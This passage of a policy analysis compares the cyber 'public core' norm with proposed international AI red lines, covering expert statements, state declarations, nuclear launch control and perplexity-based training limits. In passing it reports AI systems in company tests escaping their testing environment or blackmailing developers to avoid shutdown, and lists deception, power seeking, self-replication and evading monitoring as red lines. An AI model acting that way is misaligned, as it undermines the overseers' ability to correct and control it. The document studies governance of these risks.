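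Governments close to the commission were also among the first to adopt its norm. France, a funder, launched the Paris Call, and at least five of the six states whose ministries or agencies funded the commission signed the Paris Call on the first day. A Dutch politician proposed the EU amendments, and Dutch diplomats took the norm back to the UN. The public core norm was also the only one of the commission's norms that had been Dutch policy before the commission met, and the only one whose wording spread, which strengthens the case that government backing mattered.

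A government has good reason to promote its view through an international commission. Other states can dismiss a national paper as one country's position, but they find it harder to dismiss advice from an international panel with Chinese and Russian members. A sceptic can make this argument even if the commissioners were sincere, because the ministry helped create and pay for a body likely to share its view.

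Defenders can reply, first, that funding is a poor guide to who signed. Every EU member joined the Paris Call on its first day, and most had paid the commission nothing. Brazil, also not a funder, supported including the public core in the OEWG's report. The funders did not act as a bloc, since France, Estonia and Japan all opposed Singapore's proposal on "supranational" infrastructure. And if Dutch sponsorship were enough, the election norm should have survived too.

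The commission also changed the proposal in the 2015 Dutch report, which called for a standard against "intervention by governments". It applied the norm to everyone, extended it to tolerating attacks as well as carrying them out, and added the threshold clause, which the Paris Call then copied. The idea also drew on the 2006 users' charter and Packet Clearing House's campaign, so it did not come only from governments.

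A more basic reply is that norm entrepreneurs nearly always need a state's help. The campaigners against landmines relied on Canada to host the treaty conference, and nobody concludes that they were unimportant. The commission's importance depends on whether the Netherlands could have achieved as much alone. Its attempt in the 2016–17 GGE is not a fair test, because that group failed over a different issue.

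The sceptics are right about where the idea came from and who first promoted it. Their stronger claim, that the commission made no difference, is unproven, as is the commission's claim that it persuaded governments. No public document shows a government changing its position because of the commission. China and Britain, which objected most clearly at the UN, opposed the name that the commission had promoted for three years.

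Dutch archives could settle much of this. The final report mentions a strategic plan by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and a meeting at Harvard in August 2016, where an "Inception Group" drafted the commission's goals and membership requirements. The sceptical account would be much stronger if those papers already named the public core norm as an intended result, and weaker if they left the subject open and the commissioners chose it in Tallinn. Successive drafts from 2017, with any comments from the ministry, would show who wrote "intentionally and substantially".

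The French foreign ministry's files on the Paris Call might show whether the Call's drafters took the sentence on the public core from the commission, from Dutch diplomats or from a website. The most useful interviews would be with officials from early signatories that had not funded the commission, such as Mexico, Chile and South Korea. Researchers could ask when they first heard of the public core, who told them about it, and whether it affected the decision to sign. An official's account of dropping their opposition to the idea after meeting commissioners would be strong evidence of persuasion. People forget and tend to exaggerate their own part, so the interviews would need support from documents of the time.

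### Precision and breadth of support

Governments accepted the norm most widely in its least precise form. No group of states has endorsed the commission's long definition of the core. The Paris Call's supporters accepted at least the name and the threshold clause, while the OEWG, which has many more members, accepted neither.

The trade-off depends on more than the number of states involved. The GGE's experts, who included Russians, Chinese and Americans, agreed on more specific language than the OEWG did, probably because they met in private and had fewer positions to reconcile. The governments behind the 2022 declaration plainly promised restraint, but they did not include Russia and China, two states whose restraint would matter most.

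Whether a norm is accepted also depends on which part of it is precise. EU legislators could name DNS, BGP and IPv6 because the Cybersecurity Act does not forbid anyone to attack them. Carnegie's norm was specific about both the target and the forbidden act, and no group of governments adopted it. Every widely accepted text on the public core is vague about the target, the forbidden act, or both.

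Bundling norms together also affects support. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace wanted states to be free to accept some of its norms and reject others, and it saw a role for small groups of like-minded states that would agree on a norm and enforce it. But the Paris Call is an "undividable package", as the German Marshall Fund puts it, so a government that objected to one sentence had to stay out altogether. Microsoft's proposed treaty would also have been a package, and a binding one. Offering norms separately may keep each one fairly precise without losing the support of states that object to a different one.

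Broeders had expected governments to accept the concept first and settle its boundaries later. The commission thought governments could settle them by citing norms when they attribute attacks and by writing norms into military doctrine. Either step would restrict a government's own operations, because any definition it used to condemn an opponent's operation would also apply to its own. The second OEWG left the 2021 language unchanged, and the commission, which might have pressed for more, had closed at the end of 2021.

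## AI red lines proposed by experts and the response of states

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and an international commission have asked governments to set absolute limits on artificial intelligence. Like the GCSC, they have no authority of their own, so their proposals matter only if governments adopt them. Some proposed red lines would forbid certain uses of AI, such as letting it decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Others would forbid building or releasing systems that can do certain things, such as copy themselves without permission.

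### The Beijing statement and its successors

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior AI scientists, mainly from China and the West. Four of them started the series in Oxford in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

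- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not be able to copy itself, or make itself more capable, without "explicit human approval and assistance".
- **Power seeking.** No system should act "to unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should make it substantially easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
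- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses" or comparable damage.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

Most of these red lines concern what a system can do, regardless of who uses it. The scientists called the list non-exhaustive and promised to add to it. It covers help with designing nuclear weapons, but not their launch.

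The statement also has a plan for enforcement. Governments would require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. A country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show, by testing or even mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross the lines. The scientists also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

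On the second day of the meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research organisation FAR.AI. Few expert groups get such a hearing, but the officials' enthusiasm did not commit China to the red lines, and no government has since adopted the list.

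The later statements in the series did not expand the list as promised. Tsinghua University reported that the scientists, meeting in Venice in September 2024, called AI safety a "global public good", a phrase that supporters of the public core had also used. They wanted governments to agree on red lines and on what to do if a system crossed one. Futurism found the Venice statement "relatively vague" about the risks. According to IDAIS, the group met in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss AI systems that deceive people, and asked for red lines that outsiders could verify.

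The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, was about misuse. Participants warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can carry out now, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They asked states to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on advanced models and get better at evaluating them. These are mostly requests for action, whereas the Beijing statement had asked for restraint.

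### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began in September 2025, during the opening weeks of the UN General Assembly. It is a short public appeal managed by two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations support it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories include all four founders of IDAIS, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic chief information security officer Jason Clinton.

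Signatories urge governments "to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI", with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They don't ask for any particular red line. The organisers give examples of limits that could win broad support, but say that scientists and diplomats will have to define the lines.

The organisers' examples of forbidden uses include handing nuclear launch authority to AI, killing people with weapons that are not under meaningful human control, mass surveillance and social scoring, and deceiving people into thinking that they are talking to a human. Their examples of forbidden AI "behaviours" include releasing, without controls, AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction. They also include building systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without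 human authorisation, or systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control.

The campaign held six workshops in five countries during its first six months. The organisers report that the same six domains "surfaced independently" at every one:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
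- mass manipulation
- children's safety

"Independently" seems too strong, since one campaign ran all six workshops and had published its own examples beforehand. One workshop, held in London as part of the Athens Roundtable, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), the report on that workshop, also has chapters on AI's control of critical infrastructure and on human rights and justice, two subjects that are not among the six. The workshops are better evidence that experts have similar worries than that they would accept the same prohibition. Officials from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and other governments attended workshops, but this did not commit their governments to anything.

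### A second commission from The Hague

One expert body, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, has a direct link to the GCSC. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, which had helped run the GCSC, provided the new commission's secretariat. The Dutch government announced the commission in February 2023, at the first of the intergovernmental summits on military AI known as REAIM. The chair was Yun Byung-se, a former foreign minister of South Korea, which hosted the next summit.

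The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, the same month as the Global Call. Most of it is guidance on how to develop and use military AI responsibly. It recommends that armed forces consider legal and ethical requirements from the design stage onwards and that humans remain responsible for what AI systems do. It also supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which is a red line.

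It is hard to identify anything governments took from the commission's report. At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not sign. The principles overlap with the commission's advice, but governments had already endorsed similar ones at the 2023 and 2024 summits, before the commission reported. About 60 states had supported each of those earlier texts, so support fell in 2026.

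Governments have discussed prohibition more seriously for autonomous weapons, which campaigners have sought to ban since 2013. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), ministers and UN officials meeting in New York that September wanted negotiations on a binding instrument to begin at a UN arms conference in November. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the conference agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to write them, but left open whether the rules would be binding.

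### How far governments have gone

The table sorts what governments had accepted by early December 2026 into the degrees of adoption used for the public core.

| Degree of adoption | What governments accepted | Which governments | A prohibition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed in a declaration | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | United States, Britain and France (2022); United States and China (2024) | Yes, in effect |
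| Endorsed in a declaration | Testing and oversight of advanced AI models | At least 20 countries and the European Commission (2026) | No |
| Written into law | Bans on uses such as social scoring | European Union | Yes |
| Absorbed into a UN consensus text | No AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | UNESCO's 193 members (2021) | Yes, but not binding |
| Observed in practice | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear-armed states, as far as outsiders can tell | – |

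### Declarations about testing

On 21 September, Finland and Norway published the broadest declaration of 2026 on advanced AI, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with signatures from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories included the Netherlands, Estonia and Singapore, which had all helped fund the GCSC, but not the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

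The leaders declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

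This last request comes closest to a red line on capabilities, because it assumes that some abilities would be serious enough to require an international response. But that response would be a meeting, and the leaders did not name the thresholds or say that anyone should stop building a system that crosses one.

Campaigners noticed that the request was limited. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' concern but wanted every country to license AI companies and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). He thought governments should act now through their own laws rather than wait for a treaty.

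The declaration that President Macron launched in Paris on 9 November cites the Finnish and Norwegian text as one of its foundations. As published in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), it commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse for cyber attacks or CBRN weapons. Signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. The declaration therefore covers several of the dangers that experts want to prohibit, but as risks to test for and reduce.

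### Bans on uses

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act prohibits social scoring, harmful manipulation and several other uses of AI, and these bans have applied since February 2025. The European Commission proposed the first of them in 2021, before IDAIS or the Global Call existed, so neither could have prompted that proposal. The Act does not ban building models with dangerous capabilities, but it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's focus on uses is typical. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found prohibitions on uses nearly four times as often as prohibitions on capabilities.

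The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is often called the first binding international treaty on the subject. It requires each party to consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but it does not ban any. The convention and the AI Act both exclude military uses.

The Global Call's organisers cite UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics as evidence that red lines can win universal support. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The United States was not a member at the time. No AI red line has more formal support, but this one seems to have restrained very little. China agreed to it and has continued to run one of the world's largest systems of AI-assisted surveillance. A government can also argue that its own surveillance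 is not the "mass" kind.

### The United Nations in 2026

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had set it up for discussion and limited it to non-military AI. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, told delegates that in high-stakes decisions "machines can inform, but humans must decide", according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). He proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system open to children for dangers specific to children and would not let AI generate sexual images of them. The pledge covers one of the six domains in the Global Call, but he addressed it mainly to companies.

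Civil society groups had access to the Dialogue but doubted that their access made much difference. According to the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and rights groups, participants at a side event in Geneva concluded that such meetings had allowed people to exchange views, but that it remained unclear how outside contributions affect the results.

On 7 September the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, used the campaign's vocabulary when he asked the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". That would be a capability-based red line, and both examples come from the companies' own tests.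 *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (Arete News, 2026) adds that he wanted independent verification of safety and planned to write to the companies. Türk speaks for his office, not for governments, so his speech supports the idea of red lines but does not count as adoption by states.

The United States, the most important of the host countries, refused two weeks later. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Emmanuel Macron called for more independent auditing of models but also said that France intended to compete to build the most advanced ones.

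Trump's words do not rule out a bilateral agreement, since two governments can make a deal without creating a global body. The organisers of the Global Call report that he and President Xi Jinping discussed "guardrails" for AI at their 2026 summit. But a UN text needs American consent to be adopted by consensus, and American companies build many of the models that the red lines concern. Unlike Trump, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international cooperation and common standards for testing when they briefed the Security Council the day after his speech, according to Aguirre.

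China's statements have been more encouraging, but no more specific. In March 2026 its defence ministry said that weapon systems "must be put under human control", TRT World reported. In September the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards wrote that AI's ability to improve itself calls for "attention and vigilance". The second quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development and was looking for encouraging statements. The two statements show that Chinese officials recognise some of the dangers on the Beijing list, but not that China would accept a ban its rivals could verify.

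In November Guterres and the government of Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At that autumn's General Assembly, 135 leaders had already raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The summit's Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

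They did urge support for keeping advanced AI under human control. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. But the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms". For governments with little AI of their own, getting access to AI is probably more urgent than limiting what others may build.

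### Human control over nuclear weapons

States have come closest to adopting an AI red line on decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In September 2024 about 60 states, not including China, supported similar wording at the REAIM summit in Seoul. Two months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That December the US Congress included a policy statement on the same subject in its annual defence act.

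The UNESCO text has far more supporters, but this limit has the support of governments that have nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that any state has given AI the authority to launch them. The Soviet Union is said to have built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, that could pass on a launch order if its leaders were dead, though most accounts include a role for human officers. By 2024, Russia had not made a declaration matching the Western ones. When the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems in late 2025, both Russia and the United States voted against it. The United States had stated the principle itself but evidently did not want the Assembly to elaborate on it.

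Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that detect an incoming attack or advise a president how to respond. Their principle would be met even if a leader had ten minutes to act on a false alarm from an AI system, because the leader would still make the decision. The 2022 declaration is broader because it also covers "informing" a decision, but China has not accepted that wording. The organisers of the Global Call therefore overstate the agreement when they say the United States and China have already agreed to a ban on delegating launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions".

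Experts proposed the limit before governments declared it, but they were not the experts behind today's red-line campaigns. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and then seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Later events fit this recommendation closely. The three Western governments made their declaration in 2022, and China joined the United States in 2024.

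However, the commission presented this as existing American policy. It was advising the government to announce a limit that the armed forces already kept, so its success is little evidence that experts can persuade a government to give something up. The commission also differed from an unofficial body like the GCSC because Congress had asked for its advice. Unofficial talks may have helped with China. American and Chinese experts convened by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had been discussing military AI since 2019, but no public record shows that those talks changed either government's position.

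Most of the nongovernmental red-line proposals came too late to have caused the main declarations. An exception, the Beijing statement, preceded the Lima meeting by eight months but did not list nuclear launch. The Global Call and *Responsible by Design* appeared in 2025, after both governments had made their declarations. Later proposals include *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), whose principles conference organisers adopted after discussions among more than 100 experts.

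By November 2026 the UN's leadership was routinely repeating the limit. Guterres told the Security Council that the decision to use nuclear weapons "must rest with human beings alone", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also called integrating AI into nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe", a position that goes well beyond anything the nuclear powers have accepted.

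### The end-of-2026 deadline

The organisers of the Global Call had suggested steps for meeting their deadline. States would endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and the July Dialogue in Geneva would then produce a document listing clear and verifiable ones. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would welcome those lines and invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would begin negotiating a treaty themselves.

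None of this had happened by early December. The summit in India ended with a voluntary declaration, mostly about sharing the benefits of AI. Governments met at the Dialogue but did not agree on prohibitions, and its next session is in New York in May 2027. The 20 countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian call are the obvious candidates for a coalition of the willing, but they asked for testing and a possible new institution rather than prohibitions.

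The UN's timetable is now later than the campaign's. In Bridgetown on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within a year" (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The deadline would be November 2027, and states would still have to decide whether the framework should contain any red lines. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

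China gave the idea some support on 8 December, when it said it agreed with calls to keep AI safe and under control. It was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for a global pause or slowdown that would include China, according to Euronews' *China says it backs global framework for AI safety* (2026). The statement did not commit China to any particular limit, and the United States had rejected a global scheme less than three months earlier.

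## What the public core case implies for drafting AI red lines

Diplomats and lawyers argued for years over a few words in the public core norm, among them "public", "intentionally" and "knowingly allow". They will argue over the wording of AI red lines too if those ever reach a negotiation, so it makes sense to examine that wording just as closely now. That means asking whom the text binds, which act it forbids, what intent and severity it requires, what it protects, and who keeps the definitions up to date.

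The organisers of the Global Call suggest a use-based line that would bar anyone from delegating nuclear launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed a capability-based line, under which, without "explicit human approval and assistance", no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself".

The two sentences below rewrite these lines on the pattern of the public core norm. They are illustrations only, and nobody has proposed them.

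> **Illustration 1 (nuclear launch):** States should neither make nor knowingly allow arrangements that intentionally and substantially remove human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

> **Illustration 2 (self-improvement):** States and developers should neither conduct nor knowingly allow AI development that intentionally and substantially removes human control over the improvement of advanced AI systems.

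| | Nuclear launch: original | Illustration 1 | Self-improvement: original | Illustration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody named; in effect, nuclear-armed states | States | Nobody named; in effect, developers | States and developers |
| What it forbids | Delegating launch or other "critical" decisions | Removing human control, or knowingly allowing this | Building a system with the ability | Removing human control, or knowingly allowing this |
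| Intent | No condition | "intentionally" | No condition | "intentionally" |
| Severity | No condition | "substantially" | No condition | "substantially" |
| What it protects | Human authority over launch and command | Human control over the decision to launch | Human control over copying and improvement | Human control over improvement |

Nobody is responsible for maintaining the definitions for either original. The GCSC at least published a list of what the public core contained and revised it until the commission closed.

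### What the nuclear redraft gains and loses

The word "critical" in the original is difficult because an early-warning system that classifies a radar signal as a missile arguably makes a critical decision, even if a president makes the next one. Armed forces want AI for warning, targeting and advice, and Illustration 1 does not restrict those uses. It covers only the decision itself, which is as far as China went with the United States in Lima. Russia could probably accept it without giving up Perimeter, if human officers really do have a role in that system.

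A red line that prohibits only the intentional removal of human control does not protect against its gradual loss. Suppose an AI system recommends a response, officers have three minutes to consider it, and over the years they get used to approving whatever the system recommends. Human control is then largely gone, even though nobody intended to remove it and officers still formally approve each response.

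The word "substantially" suits a red line on nuclear launch less well than it suits the public core norm. In that norm, it exempts small attacks on the internet whose damage the world can live with, but no nuclear launch is minor enough to exempt. Including the word would probably not attract many more signatures, since the United States, Britain, France and China have all accepted human control over the launch decision without it. A drafter would do better to copy the norm's narrow object and leave out the threshold.

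### What the self-improvement redraft gains and loses

The Beijing line is easy to misquote. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes it in its introduction as "No AI system should copy or improve itself", leaving out "be able to" before "copy". The omission changes a ban on an ability into a ban on an act. Under the full wording, which the paper's interview questions used, a developer crosses the line by building a system that could improve itself, even if it never does.

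The line is also very strict. It has no threshold, so a system that makes its own code run one percent faster has improved itself. It requires human "approval and assistance", so a company that let AI agents carry out a whole research project unaided would be in breach even if its managers had approved the project. Companies are already moving in that direction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves".

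Illustration 2 would let this continue. A company could automate nine-tenths of its research, have a committee approve each new model, and comply. Leading developers could probably sign it now. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which is close to the same commitment. (Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which builds better AI in turn.)

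The loss is much greater than in the nuclear case. Evaluators can test for an ability before a developer releases a model, or even uses it internally. They cannot test in advance whether somebody will "intentionally and substantially" remove human control, so an inspector could have enforced the original line early but can enforce the redraft only after a violation. The redraft also omits copying, and it doesn't specify how much control a committee must have over a system that does most of the work and writes the reports the committee reads.

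### The specification problem

A drafter could try to fix the capability line by making it more precise. Field and colleagues asked AI researchers about such red lines and found that precision creates other problems.

Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed and were interviewed for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided on whether red lines were a good way to deal with it.

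Field and colleagues call the main difficulty a "specification problem", meaning that defining a threshold more exactly makes it a worse proxy for the risk. A forecasting researcher told them, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the thing people fear. Suppose governments banned any model that scored above 80 percent on a test of AI research skills. A model that scored 79 could still be able to run a laboratory, while another could score 85 because it was good at that test.

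The GCSC had a milder version of this problem. It found that being precise reduced support, but precision did not make its list less accurate. The root servers are easy to identify, and an attack on them is an attack on what the norm protects. With AI, an exact threshold may win support and still measure the wrong thing.

The interviewees raised other objections. One company researcher thought it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Another interviewee said a line drawn too early would hold back useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, which a ban on release would not cover. A former company researcher partly defended red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule has the advantage that people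 cannot argue their way around it.

The study is better evidence of what the objections are than of how many researchers hold them. Most of those invited did not take part, the sample was not random, and a single author developed the categories for sorting the answers. The interviewers also defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response", which is closer to an alarm than a ban. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency measures such as mandatory reporting. But the results section counts only five who clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds, though they often volunteered that preference.

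### What states have been willing to prohibit

Governments have mostly avoided the specification problem by prohibiting something else. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU. None hosts a developer of the most advanced models. The 101 documents that dealt with general-purpose AI contained 127 prohibitions, which the researchers sorted by target.

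| Target of the prohibition | Number | Share in binding law | Share naming a way to detect breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use of AI | 90 | About half | About half |
| A capability | 24 | A fifth | Two-fifths |
| A harmful outcome | 13 | – | – |

The international debate, by contrast, is largely about capabilities. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 capability prohibitions. No prohibition of any kind takes effect at a set capability threshold, only one concerns CBRN weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability.

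Four jurisdictions address loss of control in incompatible ways, so a negotiator looking for a common rule would have to draft a new one. Emirati ethics documents rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales limits self-replication and requires kill switches. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer should not proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

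Schwab and colleagues found the most prohibitions in areas where they could be added to existing criminal law or online safety law. The public core norm entered the agreed UN text in a similar way, through an existing norm on critical infrastructure. A red line on self-improving software has no legal tradition to build on, unlike red lines on mass surveillance or harm to children.

They also found that 56 percent of the prohibitions included nothing about who would notice a breach. Absolute bans, the type closest to a red line, were worse, with 27 of 39 including no means of detection.

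The mapping leaves out the United States and China, as well as all rules on defence and national security, so it cannot show what the states with the most advanced AI would accept. Its twenty jurisdictions are not a representative sample either. Countries without a leading developer have no such industry to protect, which might make them the keenest to restrain capabilities. But they also cannot regulate the development of models abroad, which may lead them to concentrate on how people use AI at home.

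### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed the kind of exact measure a capability-based line would need. On 22 November the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average. Lower scores are better. At a log-perplexity of 0.7, the geometric average of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is about 50 percent, because *e*^−0.7 is about 0.50.

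In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" to appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but said he did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. As an example of a sufficient advance, he gave a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning.

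Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the principle company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with evidence of sufficient safeguards before developers passed each one. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh, because developers would have to stop at each limit until they met a condition. But the condition is vague, and Downes will be right if developers decide for themselves when they have met it.

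Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises his argument and some of the supporting figures.

The first drawback is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

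The second problem is that a developer could easily game the limit by adjusting its training so that the loss figure got worse while the model stayed just as capable. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most plausible measures, but agreed that deliberately sabotaging the score would be trivial.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce systems that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

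Kaplan works for a competitor, and the ability scores are Anthropic's own. Still, his first objection follows from what perplexity measures, and regulators have faced it before. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new AI laws assumed models became more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Even a clear line like this can stop tracking the danger within a year or two.

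Drafters would also need to agree on how to calculate the average. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If a word contributes 1.4 to the total, the average per token is 1.4 for a model that treats the word as one token and 0.7 for a model that splits it in two, even if both predict the text equally well. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to a fixed limit than they were. OpenAI employees answered that this was easy to correct and that they were not making a specific proposal.

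Kaplan would add measures of a model's ability after all its training, of its ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has also published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they give negotiators more to argue about, such as what should happen when a model exceeds two limits and stays below three others.

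Somebody would also have to check the figures. OpenAI measured its models on a collection of its own code, which outsiders do not have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the current limits of voluntary access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so as not to help other developers. Anyone with the right data can watch a false route spread across the internet, whereas a training run takes place inside a company, which decides what others see.

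### Protecting what exists and restraining what is coming

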